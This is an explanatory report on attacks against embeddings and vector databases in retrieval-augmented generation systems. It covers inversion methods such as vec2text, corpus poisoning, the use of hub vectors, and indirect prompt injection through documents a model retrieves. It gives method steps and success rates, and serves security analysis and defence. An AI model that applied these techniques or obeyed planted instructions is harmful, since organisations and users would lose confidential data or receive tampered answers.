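# Attacks on embeddings and vector databases as a way into organisations

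## Embeddings, vector databases and the ways an attacker can reach them

An embedding, or vector, is a fixed-length list of numbers, usually several hundred to a few thousand, that a machine-learning model computes from a text, an image, a face or a voice. This embedding model is trained to give similar inputs similar numbers, so a computer can detect that two sentences are about the same thing by comparing their lists, even if the sentences share no words. A vector database stores many such lists and, given a new one, returns the closest ones.

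Many organisations use vector databases for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search fetches relevant passages for a language model to use in answering a question. An off-the-shelf model has no record of a company's travel policy or its pending lawsuits, so a RAG system looks them up in a searchable copy of the company's documents, stored partly as vectors. This copy gives attackers another target if they want to obtain the documents or tamper with the answers.

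### One memo's path through a RAG system

Suppose the head of payroll writes a memo on next year's pay and saves it in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing files at work, where five people may open it. An ingestion program, the part of the RAG system that collects documents, fetches a copy. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes one such program, which the company's engineers set up for a customer with highly sensitive files. It can read a SharePoint site only after an administrator grants it access to that site. A common shortcut is to grant the program access to every site in the organisation, which makes its credentials worth more to a thief than almost any employee's. At this stage, the five colleagues and the program can read the memo, and anyone allowed to edit it or add files to its folder can change what the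 program collects.

Next the program cuts the memo into chunks, passages that will each get one vector. AnythingLLM, an open-source RAG application that Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte tested in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), has a default chunk length of 1,000 and an overlap of 20, so each chunk repeats a little of the one before. The embedding model may run on the company's own machines or behind a vendor's API, an interface through which programs send requests over the internet. A vendor receives the memo's plain text and can read it. Elaasar and Lopes (2026) used both kinds of model in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* They ran GTR-base, which gives 768 numbers per text, locally, and also used two commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small with 1,536 and Mistral's mistral-embed with 1,024.

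The database then stores each vector together with a payload, the other data that belongs to the chunk. According to Qdrant's *Payload*, a documentation page for a popular vector database, users may store anything that fits in JSON, a common text format. In Microsoft's pipeline, the payload holds the text of the chunk and lists of the users and groups who may see it. A thief who copies such a database can read the memo without decoding any vectors. The ingestion program, the database's administrators, the cloud company that hosts it and anyone with a sufficiently powerful key can read the database and often write to it. Anyone who holds a backup can read the same data.

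One of the five colleagues now types a question about pay. The system embeds the question with the same model, and the database looks for nearby vectors. Permissions should be checked at this point. Azure AI Search, Microsoft's cloud search service, checks that the application has the right to read the index and that the person asking matches the permissions stored with the document. But both the text and the permissions are copies, which can be incomplete or out of date. If the operator forgets to copy a document's sensitivity label to each chunk, the service does not filter the chunks by label. If one of the five loses access in SharePoint, that person can still find the memo until the next ingestion run. Microsoft's customer knew of this delay and accepted it.

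Finally, the system adds the best chunks to the language model's context, the text the model works from, alongside the operator's instructions and the question. The colleague reads the answer. The model's host can read the chunks, and so can anyone with access to logs of the exchange. Whoever wrote a retrieved chunk has put text into the model's input without needing access to the model.

### A search worked by hand

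The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, and a higher value means a closer match. For vectors of length 1, the denominator is 1, so the calculation is just to multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. Real embeddings are far too long to work through on paper, but three numbers are enough to show the method. In this example, the question about pay has the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0), the payroll memo (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the canteen menu (0, 0.6, 0.8), all of length 1.

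- Question and memo: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees.
- Question and menu: 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.36, an angle of about 69 degrees.

A search for the best match returns the memo. Unless the operator has set a minimum score, a search for the best two also returns the menu, however little it has to do with pay. Raelijohn and colleagues saw this when they sent AnythingLLM strings of random letters. The language model generally declined to answer, but the search still fetched chunks.

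The arithmetic also shows how tampering works. If an attacker added a file whose vector was (0.8, 0.6, 0), it would score a perfect 1 and push the memo into second place, even though the database was working as designed.

### What attackers want and what they need

An attacker can try to read data out or change what the system returns. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes the first aim as privacy compromise and the second as integrity violation in its taxonomy of attacks on AI. Attacks that read data out include embedding inversion, which reconstructs an input from its vector, and attribute inference, which reveals a property of the input, such as a diagnosis or a topic, without reconstructing it. The main way to change results is corpus poisoning, which adds documents designed to be returned for chosen queries. Which of these attacks are possible depends on what the attacker has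 access to.

| What the attacker holds | Use for reading data out | Use for changing results |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen vectors | The raw material for inversion and attribute inference | Little by themselves |
| Queries to the embedding model | Making text-vector pairs on which to train an inversion attack | Testing how close a draft document lies to a question |
| Leaked text-vector pairs | A substitute for queries when the model is out of reach | Training a stand-in for the model |
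| Permission to add a document | Planting instructions that lead an assistant to disclose data | Corpus poisoning |
| Only a chat window | Coaxing out passages; narrowing down which embedding model is in use | Little, unless the system keeps chats or answers for reuse |

An attacker can rarely recover text from stolen vectors alone. Raelijohn and colleagues reviewed six published inversion methods and concluded that all of them needed either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked pairs of texts and their vectors. Access to commercial embedding models is easy to get, because vendors sell it to anyone. Elaasar and Lopes consider an attacker who has some stolen vectors and knows which model produced them. Such an attacker can send that model their own texts and collect as many pairs as they can pay for. Leaked pairs are valuable only when the organisation runs a model that outsiders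 cannot query.

Keeping the embedding model's name secret doesn't always help much. Raelijohn and colleagues identified the model by comparing the documents a system returned with those that each candidate model would have returned. They assumed that the attacker has the same documents, that the right model is among the candidates and that the system shows users what it retrieved. Those conditions fit a public help desk better than a payroll archive. But a public help desk can still hold secrets. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes how systems also turn users' queries into vectors and store or transmit them. In a system built on public medical leaflets, for example, the most sensitive text may well be a user's question.

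An attacker may need little access to add a document. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, treats insert-only access as the realistic case. The attacker can add documents but cannot read or delete existing ones, as when a knowledge base draws on Wikipedia or LinkedIn pages that the attacker can alter. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) counts anyone who can edit a shared wiki page as an attacker with write access, which inside a company includes much of the staff and any outsider who has taken over one account. An attacker who also knows the embedding model's internals can calculate which wording changes would move a document's vector towards the target question. Experiments tend to assume write access. *ToxicRAG* (2026) lets its attacker add one document per target question and does not address whether any particular deployment would allow it. A support system that indexes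 every incoming customer email would allow it, but a folder open to only five people would not.

### Attacks on the numbers and attacks on everything else

Some attacks on systems that hold embeddings are not attacks on the embeddings themselves. A rough test is to ask whether the attack would still work if the system used keyword search instead of vectors.

Inversion does not work without embeddings, because it extracts information from a model's internal representations. This makes it a latent-space attack. Corpus poisoning is also one when it exploits the geometry of those representations, for instance by tuning a document's wording until its vector lies close to that of the target question. The boundary is less clear for corpus poisoning, since people have long stuffed web pages with keywords to climb search rankings, and a planted document that simply discusses the right subject might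 rank well in either keyword or vector search.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks that place instructions in content an AI system is likely to retrieve, so that the system follows them as if they came from its user or operator. These attacks don't need a vector database, since an email or a web page can carry the instructions just as well. Greshake and colleagues also pointed out that the method requires less technical skill than other attacks on machine learning, and little knowledge of the model. The attack often depends on a search, in which case a planted document has to rank high enough to be retrieved and the language model then has to follow its instructions. An experiment that records only the final bad answer can't show how much the vector search contributed.

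Attackers can also get in through an ordinary break-in, using a stolen password, an unprotected server or a software flaw. According to Antipov (2026), in *Qdrant взломана. Хакеры захватили административный доступ к облаку*, intruders used stolen automation credentials to gain administrative access to Qdrant's cloud in late November 2026. They would have needed no knowledge of embeddings to do this. In such a break-in, the representation matters only if the payload lacks the source text, because the thief then has only the vectors.

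### Why vectors seemed safe to store

For years many people assumed that vectors alone were useless to a thief. A person cannot learn anything by reading 768 decimals. The embedding model also turns texts of any length into lists of the same size, which suggests that it keeps the gist and discards the wording; Elaasar and Lopes describe a common assumption that embeddings are "privacy-preserving by construction". Trying every possible sentence until one produces the right vector is also hopeless, because a vocabulary of 30,000 words allows about 6 × 10⁴⁴ sequences of ten words.

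*Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (Song and Raghunathan, 2020) was an early and systematic challenge to the idea that an embedding is safer than text because it is "simply a vector of real numbers". In the attack it describes, the attacker embeds a large amount of other people's text and trains a network to predict the words directly from each vector. Song and Raghunathan tested this on 100,000 sentences from a collection of books, using four embedding models. After training on other sentences from the same collection, their better network recovered between 56 and 72 per cent of the words, depending on the model, and between 54 and 77 per cent of its guesses were right. When they trained it on Wikipedia instead, the recovery rates fell by only one to four percentage points, so an attacker does not need text that resembles the victim's.

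Embeddings can also reveal who wrote a text. With 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author, a simple classifier using certain embeddings identified a sentence's author 1.5 to 3 times as well as earlier methods. Attempts to tell whether a given text had been in an embedding model's training data were less successful, doing modestly better than guessing for rare words and barely better for common ones.

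The inversion attack recovered an unordered set of words from a short sentence. This is less revealing than a stolen memo, but still a risk, because a set that contained "redundancies", "Leeds" and "March" would be enough for a journalist or a competitor. In 2023, the inversion method vec2text also recovered word order, and Elaasar and Lopes later used it on newer commercial models.

Since then, evidence has accumulated unevenly. Theory can show that a vector contains enough information to determine its text, but not whether anyone will obtain the vector. Laboratory experiments measure how often an attack succeeds under conditions the researchers chose, and Elaasar and Lopes claim no more than that for their own figures. A demonstration on a commercial product is stronger evidence in one respect, because the attack has to get past the vendor's protections at the time, though the vendor may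 have fixed the flaw since. Internet scans and flaw records show how many databases are exposed or run faulty software, but usually not who got in. A breach is the only direct evidence of what real intruders do, and only as far as the victim's logs record it. Tests of defences hold only for the attacks that the testers tried. Official guidance records what agencies and regulators expect of organisations, but its warnings do not show that an attack has happened.

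## Theory: why a vector can give back its text and why some vectors turn up in many searches

### Room for the text

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Identifying one token out of 100,000 takes log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, so a sentence of 32 tokens takes about 532 bits if every sequence is equally likely. An embedding of 1,536 numbers at 32 bits each occupies 49,152 bits, about 92 times as many. Storing only the sign of each number would still leave 1,536 bits, nearly three times as many as the sentence takes.

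Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tested how much of this capacity a language model can use. They adjusted a separate vector for each text, without an embedding model, until a language model could reproduce the text from it. They fitted as many as 1,568 tokens into one vector, well short of the theoretical capacity. The limit depended on how hard the text was to predict, not its length. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) repeated the experiment with the stricter requirement that the model reproduce every token, and reached slightly shorter texts.

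These experiments show that a vector can hold a text if it is made for that purpose. Embedding models are made for a different purpose, so their vectors need not preserve the text. In principle, all 1,536 numbers could be used to record only the passage's length. In practice, many models lose information through mean pooling, which means they compute a vector for each token and then store only the average. If the token vectors were single numbers, a text with the values 1 and 5 would have the same average as one with 2 and 4.

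*Why Mean Pooling Works* (Hara, Kurita and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this matters by scoring 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the averages coincide although the token vectors are spread out very differently. BERT, an older language model, averaged 0.396, and GTE-base, an embedding model built from it, averaged only 0.018. Most of the embedding models tested scored lower than their parent models, though one scored higher. A low score is encouraging for an attacker, but it reflects only the spread of the token vectors, so the exact wording may still be lost.

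### Why training keeps detail

The usual way to build an embedding model is contrastive training. The model gets a text, its true partner (a question and the passage that answers it, say) and a number of wrong partners, and has to score the true one highest. If one wrong partner is last year's pay memo and the right one is this year's, the model can succeed only by putting the year into the vector. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) derived a formula for this:

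I ≥ log₂ N − L

I is the mutual information, the number of bits of information that one member of a pair carries about the other. N is the number of candidates, and L is the average error score in bits. A model that always picks the right candidate out of 1,024, with L close to 0, must have captured about 10 bits.

Ten bits is far less than 532, but it is only a minimum. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) points out that the formula is loose whenever the true information exceeds log N. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) argues that the training objective is a bound on a different statistical quantity, and that it is wrong to see contrastive training as essentially a way to maximise information. So there is good reason to expect detail in the vectors, but no formula for how much they hold.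 Training also pulls paraphrases together, which removes differences in wording between texts with the same meaning.

The attacker can make up for some of the loss because ordinary prose is predictable. If a language model can predict tokens well enough to leave an average of 4 bits of uncertainty in each, the 32-token sentence needs 128 bits from the vector instead of 532. Song and Raghunathan's attack recovered words without their order, but an English speaker can tell that "the board approved the redundancies" is a likelier sentence than "the redundancies approved the board".

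Guessing is least reliable for the words an attacker most wants. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) observes that rare words such as "gangrene" take many more bits to convey than common ones such as "the". A reconstructed payroll memo might therefore read perfectly but give the wrong salary.

### The injectivity theorem

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this holds for almost all decoder-only transformers, the design behind most chat models. Such a model computes a hidden state, which is a list of numbers, for every token at every layer. Each hidden state depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so the last token's state depends on the whole prompt.

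The proof applies to models with a finite vocabulary and a finite maximum prompt length. The model's operations must be real-analytic, meaning smooth enough for a power series to describe them around any point. Its weights must start from random values with a continuous distribution, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, the probability that any two prompts share a last hidden state is zero.

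To see why, take two different prompts, s and s′, and write r(s; θ) for the last hidden state that a model with weights θ computes for s. Define

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

This is zero exactly when the two prompts collide. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, in the way that a curve drawn on paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one set of weights that separates the two prompts. If the prompts end in different tokens, the construction switches off the rest of the network, so that the last state is the final token's vector plus its position vector. If the prompts differ earlier, it sets an attention head, which carries information between positions, to attend to the first difference. Random weights therefore have zero probability of making the two prompts collide. There are only finitely many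 pairs of prompts, so the probability that any pair collides is also zero. This remains true after training, because a gradient step cannot map a region that has volume into a set that has none. Someone can still build a collision by hand, for instance by giving two vocabulary items the same vector.

Nikolaou and colleagues also turned the theorem into a recovery algorithm, SIPIT, which needs the hidden states of all the tokens at one layer. The first state depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens from the vocabulary until one reproduces that state. It keeps that token and finds each later token the same way, using the tokens already recovered. For T tokens and a vocabulary of size |V|, this takes at most T × |V| trials. Ten tokens from the 32,000-token vocabulary of Mistral-7B need at most 320,000 trials, while there are about 10⁴⁵ possible prompts. The method tolerates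 errors in the states as long as each error is smaller than half the distance between the states of the two closest candidates.

Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states and appended every vocabulary token to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again with no collisions. SIPIT recovered all of 100 20-token prompts from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds each on average. It also recovered 50 ten-token prompts from each of two larger models with 4-bit weights, after trying less than 0.22 per cent of the vocabulary per token on average.

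### From hidden states to stored embeddings

SIPIT needs more than the one vector per chunk that a vector database holds. Nikolaou and colleagues write that the last hidden state determines the prompt in principle, but they leave to future work an efficient way to recover the prompt from that state alone. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes the same distinction by counting a model as invertible only if someone can find the inverse in practice.

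The stored vector also differs from the one the theorem describes. Many embedding models average their token vectors, and some operators keep only the first few hundred numbers of each embedding to save space. Both operations are smooth, so a similar proof might work, but the theorem does not cover them. Even if it did, two vectors that count as different could differ only in the twelfth decimal place.

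Rounding is not smooth, and it can make two vectors identical. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, worked out how much of it is safe. Let m be the smallest distance between any two vectors in a collection. A disturbance smaller than m/2 can never make two of them coincide, whereas a larger one can move the closest pair to their midpoint. Rounding each of d numbers to the nearest multiple of δ moves a vector by at most √d × δ/2, so there are no collisions if

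δ < m/√d

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with d = 4,096, the step has to be less than a sixty-fourth of m. When von Strauss rounded that model's hidden states to 8 bits, no two prompts in the sample collided, but at 4 bits 1,713 pairs did. This result is consistent with SIPIT's success on 4-bit models, because those models had low-precision weights but fine-grained hidden states. Whether coarser storage protects an organisation has to be tested by experiment.

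More fundamentally, the theorem treats hidden states as exact real numbers, whereas a computer stores them with finite precision. A state made of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different values. Llama-3.1's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, roughly 17 bits each, so there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible states, and some prompts must share a state. Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, though, so the count does not show that any two real documents share one.

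### Formal limits on reconstruction

A defender would like a guarantee in the other direction: whatever the attack, it succeeds no more than so often. Noorbakhsh and colleagues prove one for hidden states that a phone or laptop sends to a cloud server, using Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. The same inequality applies to a stored vector:

P(exact recovery) ≤ (I + 1) / log₂ M

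I is the number of bits the vector reveals about the text, and M is the number of possible texts. For the 32-token sentence, log₂ M is 532. If the vector revealed 100 bits, no method could recover the exact text more than 19 per cent of the time.

Getting I that low is difficult. Without further measures, only the vector's size limits I, and at 49,152 bits the right-hand side is about 92, which places no limit on a probability. The bound falls below 1 only when the vector is cut to sixteen 32-bit numbers, where it is 96 per cent. Noorbakhsh and colleagues lower I further by training a narrow bottleneck into the model. They also prove that a fixed, reversible change to the numbers removes no information. An attack network trained alongside such a change recovered only about half the tokens, but a new one trained afterwards recovered more than 85 per cent.

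This form of the bound also treats all texts as equally likely. With I = 0, it would cap the attacker's success rate at 1 in 532. But if one in twenty chunks is the same confidentiality notice, an attacker who always guesses that notice will be right 5 per cent of the time without seeing a vector.

*From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) derives new lower bounds on reconstruction error and identifies a similar weakness in a 2022 bound by Guo and colleagues. In its usable form, the 2022 bound assumes an attacker whose errors average out to zero. For data made of 784 numbers between 0 and 1, Guo and colleagues labelled a mean squared error of 1 "perfect privacy". But an attacker who ignores the model and guesses one half for every number has a mean squared error of at most a quarter. Such guarantees are weakest against attackers with good prior knowledge, and a modern language model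 gives an attacker a great deal of it.

### Hubs

Geometry also affects which vectors a search returns. For a collection of points, let N_k(x) be the number of other points that have x among their k nearest neighbours. The average of N_k is always k. A point whose N_k is far above k is a hub, and hubness is the tendency of a collection to have hubs.

A vector near the average of the others can become a hub. In an extreme case, 1,000 vectors of length 1 are all at right angles to one another. Any two are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, but the average of all 1,000 is only √(1 − 1/1,000) ≈ 1.00 from each of them. If that average is stored as a further vector, it becomes the nearest neighbour of all 1,000 others, so N₁ = 1,000 where the mean count is 1. This arrangement needs at least 1,000 dimensions, but embeddings have that many, and random vectors in such spaces come close to it. *High-Dimensional Concentration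 and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, 2026) shows that the cosine similarity of two independent random vectors centred on zero shrinks like 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. At 1,536 dimensions it is typically about 0.03, so the two vectors are nearly at right angles.

Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, found the effect in random data without any planted centre. They drew 10,000 points from a normal distribution and measured the skewness of N₅, which is near zero when the counts are symmetrical and large when a few points have enormous ones. It was 0.118 in 3 dimensions, 2.055 in 20 and 19.210 in 100. The hubs were the points that happened to lie nearest the mean. If each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared distance from a point x to the rest is

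‖x‖² + d

so a point closer to the centre is closer to everything. In 100 dimensions, a typical point is about 10 from the centre and 14.1 from the others. One that is 8.5 from the centre is about 13.1 from the others. That gap of 1 is larger than the standard deviation of the distances, about 0.9, which is enough to put the central point on a great many lists. Radovanović and colleagues proved that the gap widens as dimensions increase.

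Vector databases mostly use cosine similarity, under which the effect can be much weaker. In the extreme case above, the average has a cosine of only 0.03 with each of the 1,000 vectors, and in random data chance variation would hide so small a lead. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) reports that scaling normally distributed data to unit length cut its skewness from 11.62 to 0.37. *Down with the Hierarchy* (2024), which counted how often searches visited each point in an index, found no dramatic skew under cosine distance even at 1,536 dimensions.

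In a set of film reviews that Radovanović and colleagues represented by word counts, skewness was 8.8 under cosine distance. Word counts are never negative, so the vectors all point in broadly the same direction, and those nearest that direction are close to all the others. Lopez Fune notes that real embeddings are often off-centre too. *HypRAG* (2026) ran 6,980 queries against 100,000 passages and found that with one way of forming the vectors, 97.45 per cent of the passages never appeared in a top ten. The top tens could include at most 69,800 different passages, but an even spread would have left out only about 30 per cent.

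Real data also forms clusters, and hubs tend to sit near the centre of each. Li, Zhou and colleagues examined embeddings of encyclopaedia text in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) and found almost no vectors close to the overall centre or the cluster centres, under either distance measure. An attacker who can insert vectors can therefore place them in these empty regions, which are the best positions for turning up in many searches.

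### Cost, noise and long texts

None of these results shows how much work it takes to recover a text from one stored vector. A trained inversion network avoids an infeasible search through every possible sentence, but no theorem gives the number of text-vector pairs it needs or how often it will be right. It is also unproven whether the attacker needs the victim's model, since different models may share much of their geometry.

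The effect of noise is only partly understood. The m/2 rule gives the noise level at which two vectors can first become identical. A practical attack may fail with much less noise than that, or may still recover the topic and most of the names with far more noise than it takes to make exact recovery impossible.

Long texts should be harder to recover from their vectors. Von Strauss tested prompts of 16 to 512 tokens and found that the hardest-to-separate pairs differed less per changed token in longer prompts, especially in larger models. Changing a single figure in a long chunk would then shift the vector only slightly, and a little noise could hide the shift. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) proves that averaging over more vectors draws the results towards the mean of the whole collection, so a long document on mixed subjects may lose its detail and drift towards the region where hubs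 form. Embedding models also have a maximum input length. If the software cuts off the excess, that text does not affect the vector, so no attack on the vector can recover it.

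## Experiments on recovering text when the embedding model is known

Theory does not settle how hard it is to recover a text from one stored vector, so researchers have measured it by attacking vectors whose source texts they already know. In these experiments, the attacker knows which model produced the stolen vectors and can query it, as any customer of a commercial vendor can.

### How vec2text works

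Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) introduced vec2text in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. It treats inversion as a search for the text whose own vector is closest to the stolen one:

x̂ = arg maxₓ cos(φ(x), e)

Here e is the stolen vector, φ is the embedding model and x is any text. Nobody can try every x, so vec2text starts with a rough guess and improves it.

1. The attacker embeds a large collection of ordinary text and trains a small language model, the inverter, to produce each text from its vector. Given the stolen vector, the inverter writes a first guess, which is usually on the right subject but wrong in many of its words.
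2. The attacker sends this guess to the embedding model and gets back its vector, ê.
3. The attacker subtracts one vector from the other. The difference, e − ê, carries information about what is wrong with the guess, and the cosine similarity measures how far off it is.
4. A second model, the corrector, takes the stolen vector, the guess's vector, the difference between them and the words of the guess, and writes a new guess. Its training examples are the inverter's own mistakes.
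5. The attacker embeds the new guess and repeats the process, up to 50 times in the experiments.

Beam search makes the attack more thorough by keeping several guesses at once. With a width of eight, the corrector generates eight new versions of each of eight guesses. The attacker embeds all 64 and keeps the eight closest to the stolen vector.

Morris and colleagues give the example of a Wikipedia sentence about the German artist Nabo Gass, born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess had his name right but put his birth on 11 August 1974 in Erlangen, and its similarity to the target was 0.85. The second had the right year but the wrong day and town, and its similarity was 0.99. The third was right except for a comma, and the fourth was exact, with a similarity of 1.00. Two different texts almost never have the same vector, so the attacker can check a result without seeing the original.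 But the match has to be nearly perfect, because even the guess with the wrong day and town reached 0.99.

On 32-token Wikipedia passages embedded with GTR-base, the inverter's first output never matched the original exactly. Fifty rounds of correction raised the exact-match rate to 41 per cent, and beam search raised it to 92 per cent. This result is from 2023 and applies to a 2021 embedding model and passages of about 25 words.

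Most of the improvement came from re-embedding. In a separate comparison, a corrector that received the guess's vector got 52 per cent of passages exactly right after 50 rounds, compared with 4 per cent for one without it. The quality of the first guess hardly mattered, as vec2text still recovered 50 per cent of passages in 20 rounds when it started from random tokens. Cutting off an intruder's access to an organisation's private embedding model would therefore weaken this attack, even if the intruder had already trained the inverter.

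The attack was also cheap. In 2023, Morris and colleagues put the price of embedding five million 70-token documents at $35. Their slowest training run took about two days on four graphics cards.

### The 2025 reproduction

Seputis, Langerak and colleagues (2025) repeated these tests in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, using the trained models released by Morris and colleagues. For GTR-base, they recovered 94 per cent of 1,000 passages exactly. For text-embedding-ada-002, an older OpenAI model, they recovered 8.1 per cent of passages averaging 81 tokens, against 8.0 per cent in the original study.

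Seputis and colleagues could not confirm the original figure of 60.9 per cent for the same OpenAI model at 32 tokens, because Morris and colleagues never released the inverter for that length. The released inverter, trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, recovered only 4.8 per cent. This suggests that an attacker may have to train a separate inverter for the chunk length in the stolen database. But length cannot fully explain the failure, because the same 128-token inverter recovered naturally short questions almost perfectly. Seputis and colleagues have no clear explanation for it.

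More rounds and a wider beam both improved the reconstructions, but for an attacker with limited computing time, extra rounds usually helped more.

### Newer commercial models

Elaasar and Lopes retrained vec2text for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, with GTR-base for comparison. They tested 800 texts in each of five categories, all 60 to 80 characters long, about the length of an email subject line. They allowed at most five corrections and did not use beam search. They counted a reconstruction as an exact match if it was identical to the original, ignoring capitalisation and stray spaces.

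| Texts | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased general instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short code snippets | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The low figures for GTR-base are compatible with the earlier 92 per cent. The 2023 attack used 50 rounds and beam search, and its inverter had trained on 32-token Wikipedia passages like those in the test. Elaasar and Lopes trained theirs on web passages of up to 128 tokens and tested it on other kinds of text. A more patient attacker might well get better results than those in the table.

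The health-related texts are prompts of the kind people type into chatbots, not patient records. Elaasar and Lopes picked them out by keywords such as "symptom" and "vaccine". Many such prompts use stock phrases, which may have made them easier to recover. The OpenAI model had the highest exact-match rate in every category, but the three models differ in too many ways to attribute this to the length of its vectors. Elaasar and Lopes trained each attack only once and gave no confidence intervals. With 800 texts per category, a gap as small as 9.9 versus 9.0 per cent could easily be due to chance.

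For text-embedding-3-small, the inverter took about 13 hours to train and the corrector about 48, on five GPUs. All three attacks together took about 773 GPU-hours. An attacker needs to train the attack only once per embedding model, and can then use it on any database whose vectors come from that model. Inverting 800 texts took about 55 minutes on one GPU, or roughly four seconds each. At that speed, inverting a million stolen vectors would take about 48 days on one GPU, and an attacker could divide the work among several.

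Elaasar and Lopes did not run a no-embedding baseline to show how much text a language model can guess on its own. This probably makes little difference for exact matches. Xiao (2026), in *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that a language model without the vector wrote fluent text but got only 2.1 per cent of the tokens right, so it would almost never reproduce a whole sentence. The missing baseline matters more for BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning. Every prose category scored above 87 out of 100, but two unrelated English sentences can also score high, so it is unclear how much of the 87 comes from the stolen vector.

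### Inversion without re-embedding

Xiao's attack uses masked diffusion instead of the correction loop. In masked diffusion, a model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several passes. On each pass, it predicts the words for all the blanks at once, using the words it has already filled in. One version then blanks out the 5 per cent of words with the lowest confidence scores and predicts them again. The model receives the stolen vector through adaptive layer normalisation. At every layer, the vector controls how much the model scales and shifts its internal numbers, so it can influence every word.

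The parallel version of the method needs only eight passes per text and does not query the embedding model after training. Someone who had access long enough to embed two million training texts could still use the attack after losing that access. The attack would also avoid any vendor limit on queries, and the vendor would not see an unusual stream of near-identical texts.

Xiao tested the method on 32-token texts and three open embedding models. Token accuracy was 81.3 per cent for Qwen3-Embedding, 78.8 per cent for EmbeddingGemma and 76.0 per cent for jina-embeddings-v3. Xiao measured these accuracies on the training data, so they do not show how well the attack works on new texts. Xiao's web page about the method gives the 81.3 per cent without this caveat. All three figures come from filling in the blanks one at a time from left to right, which is slower than the parallel method.

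The best exact-match rate was 13.1 per cent. In a test on one sentence translated into ten languages, the average similarity between the reconstruction's vector and the target was at best 0.59 to 0.72, depending on the embedding model, whereas vec2text routinely reached 0.99 on short English texts. Xiao attributes the gap to a lack of feedback, since the model never compares its output's vector with the stolen one. This fits the drop from 52 to 4 per cent when Morris and colleagues removed feedback from vec2text.

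### Why chunk length matters

The chunks in a real document store are usually much longer than the texts in these experiments. Even if AnythingLLM's default chunk length of 1,000 is in characters, a full chunk holds 200 tokens or more. Vec2text gets much worse at recovering texts as they get longer.

The table below shows this for text-embedding-ada-002 using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many sequences of one to four words a reconstruction shares with the original. The first column of scores is from Morris and colleagues and the second from Seputis and colleagues, who used 200 texts of each kind.

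| Texts | Average tokens | BLEU, 2023 | BLEU, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 16 | 95.5 | 95.1 |
| Tweets | 24 | 80.7 | 57.7 |
| Web passages | 72 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 95 | 32.7 | 14.7 |
| News | 128 | 14.5 | 7.9 |

Several of the 2025 scores are much lower. Seputis and colleagues suspect that the original study used versions of the inverter that were never made public, and they found that some of the study's samples had as few as 90 texts. The rows also differ in the source of the texts as well as their length. The inverter had trained on web passages from the same collection as those in the third row, which gave it an advantage on them that it didn't have on news.

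The share of passages recovered exactly would fall with length even if each token were no harder to recover, because a longer text has more places for an error. In the original study, 60.9 per cent of 32-token passages came back exactly. If errors were independent, that would mean the attack got 98.5 per cent of tokens right. At that accuracy, about 29 per cent of 81-token passages would come back exactly, but only 8 per cent did. So individual tokens were also harder to recover in the longer passages, with an error rate about twice as high.

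Morris and colleagues did not test vec2text beyond 128 tokens, although popular embedding models accept thousands. *Rep2Text* (2025) went up to 256, but it inverted the hidden state of a language model's last token, not a stored embedding. Its word-overlap score fell from 0.46 out of 1 at 16 tokens to 0.30 at 128 and stayed there at 256. Its topic-recovery score was still 0.68 at 256 tokens. If stored embeddings behave similarly, a thief with the vector of a full-length chunk would probably learn the chunk's subject and some of its vocabulary, but rarely its wording.

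The risk is therefore greatest for short texts, such as search queries, chat messages and single database fields. The last chunk of a document may also be short, since it contains whatever is left over. An organisation that embeds its documents sentence by sentence to get more precise search results also makes them easier to reconstruct.

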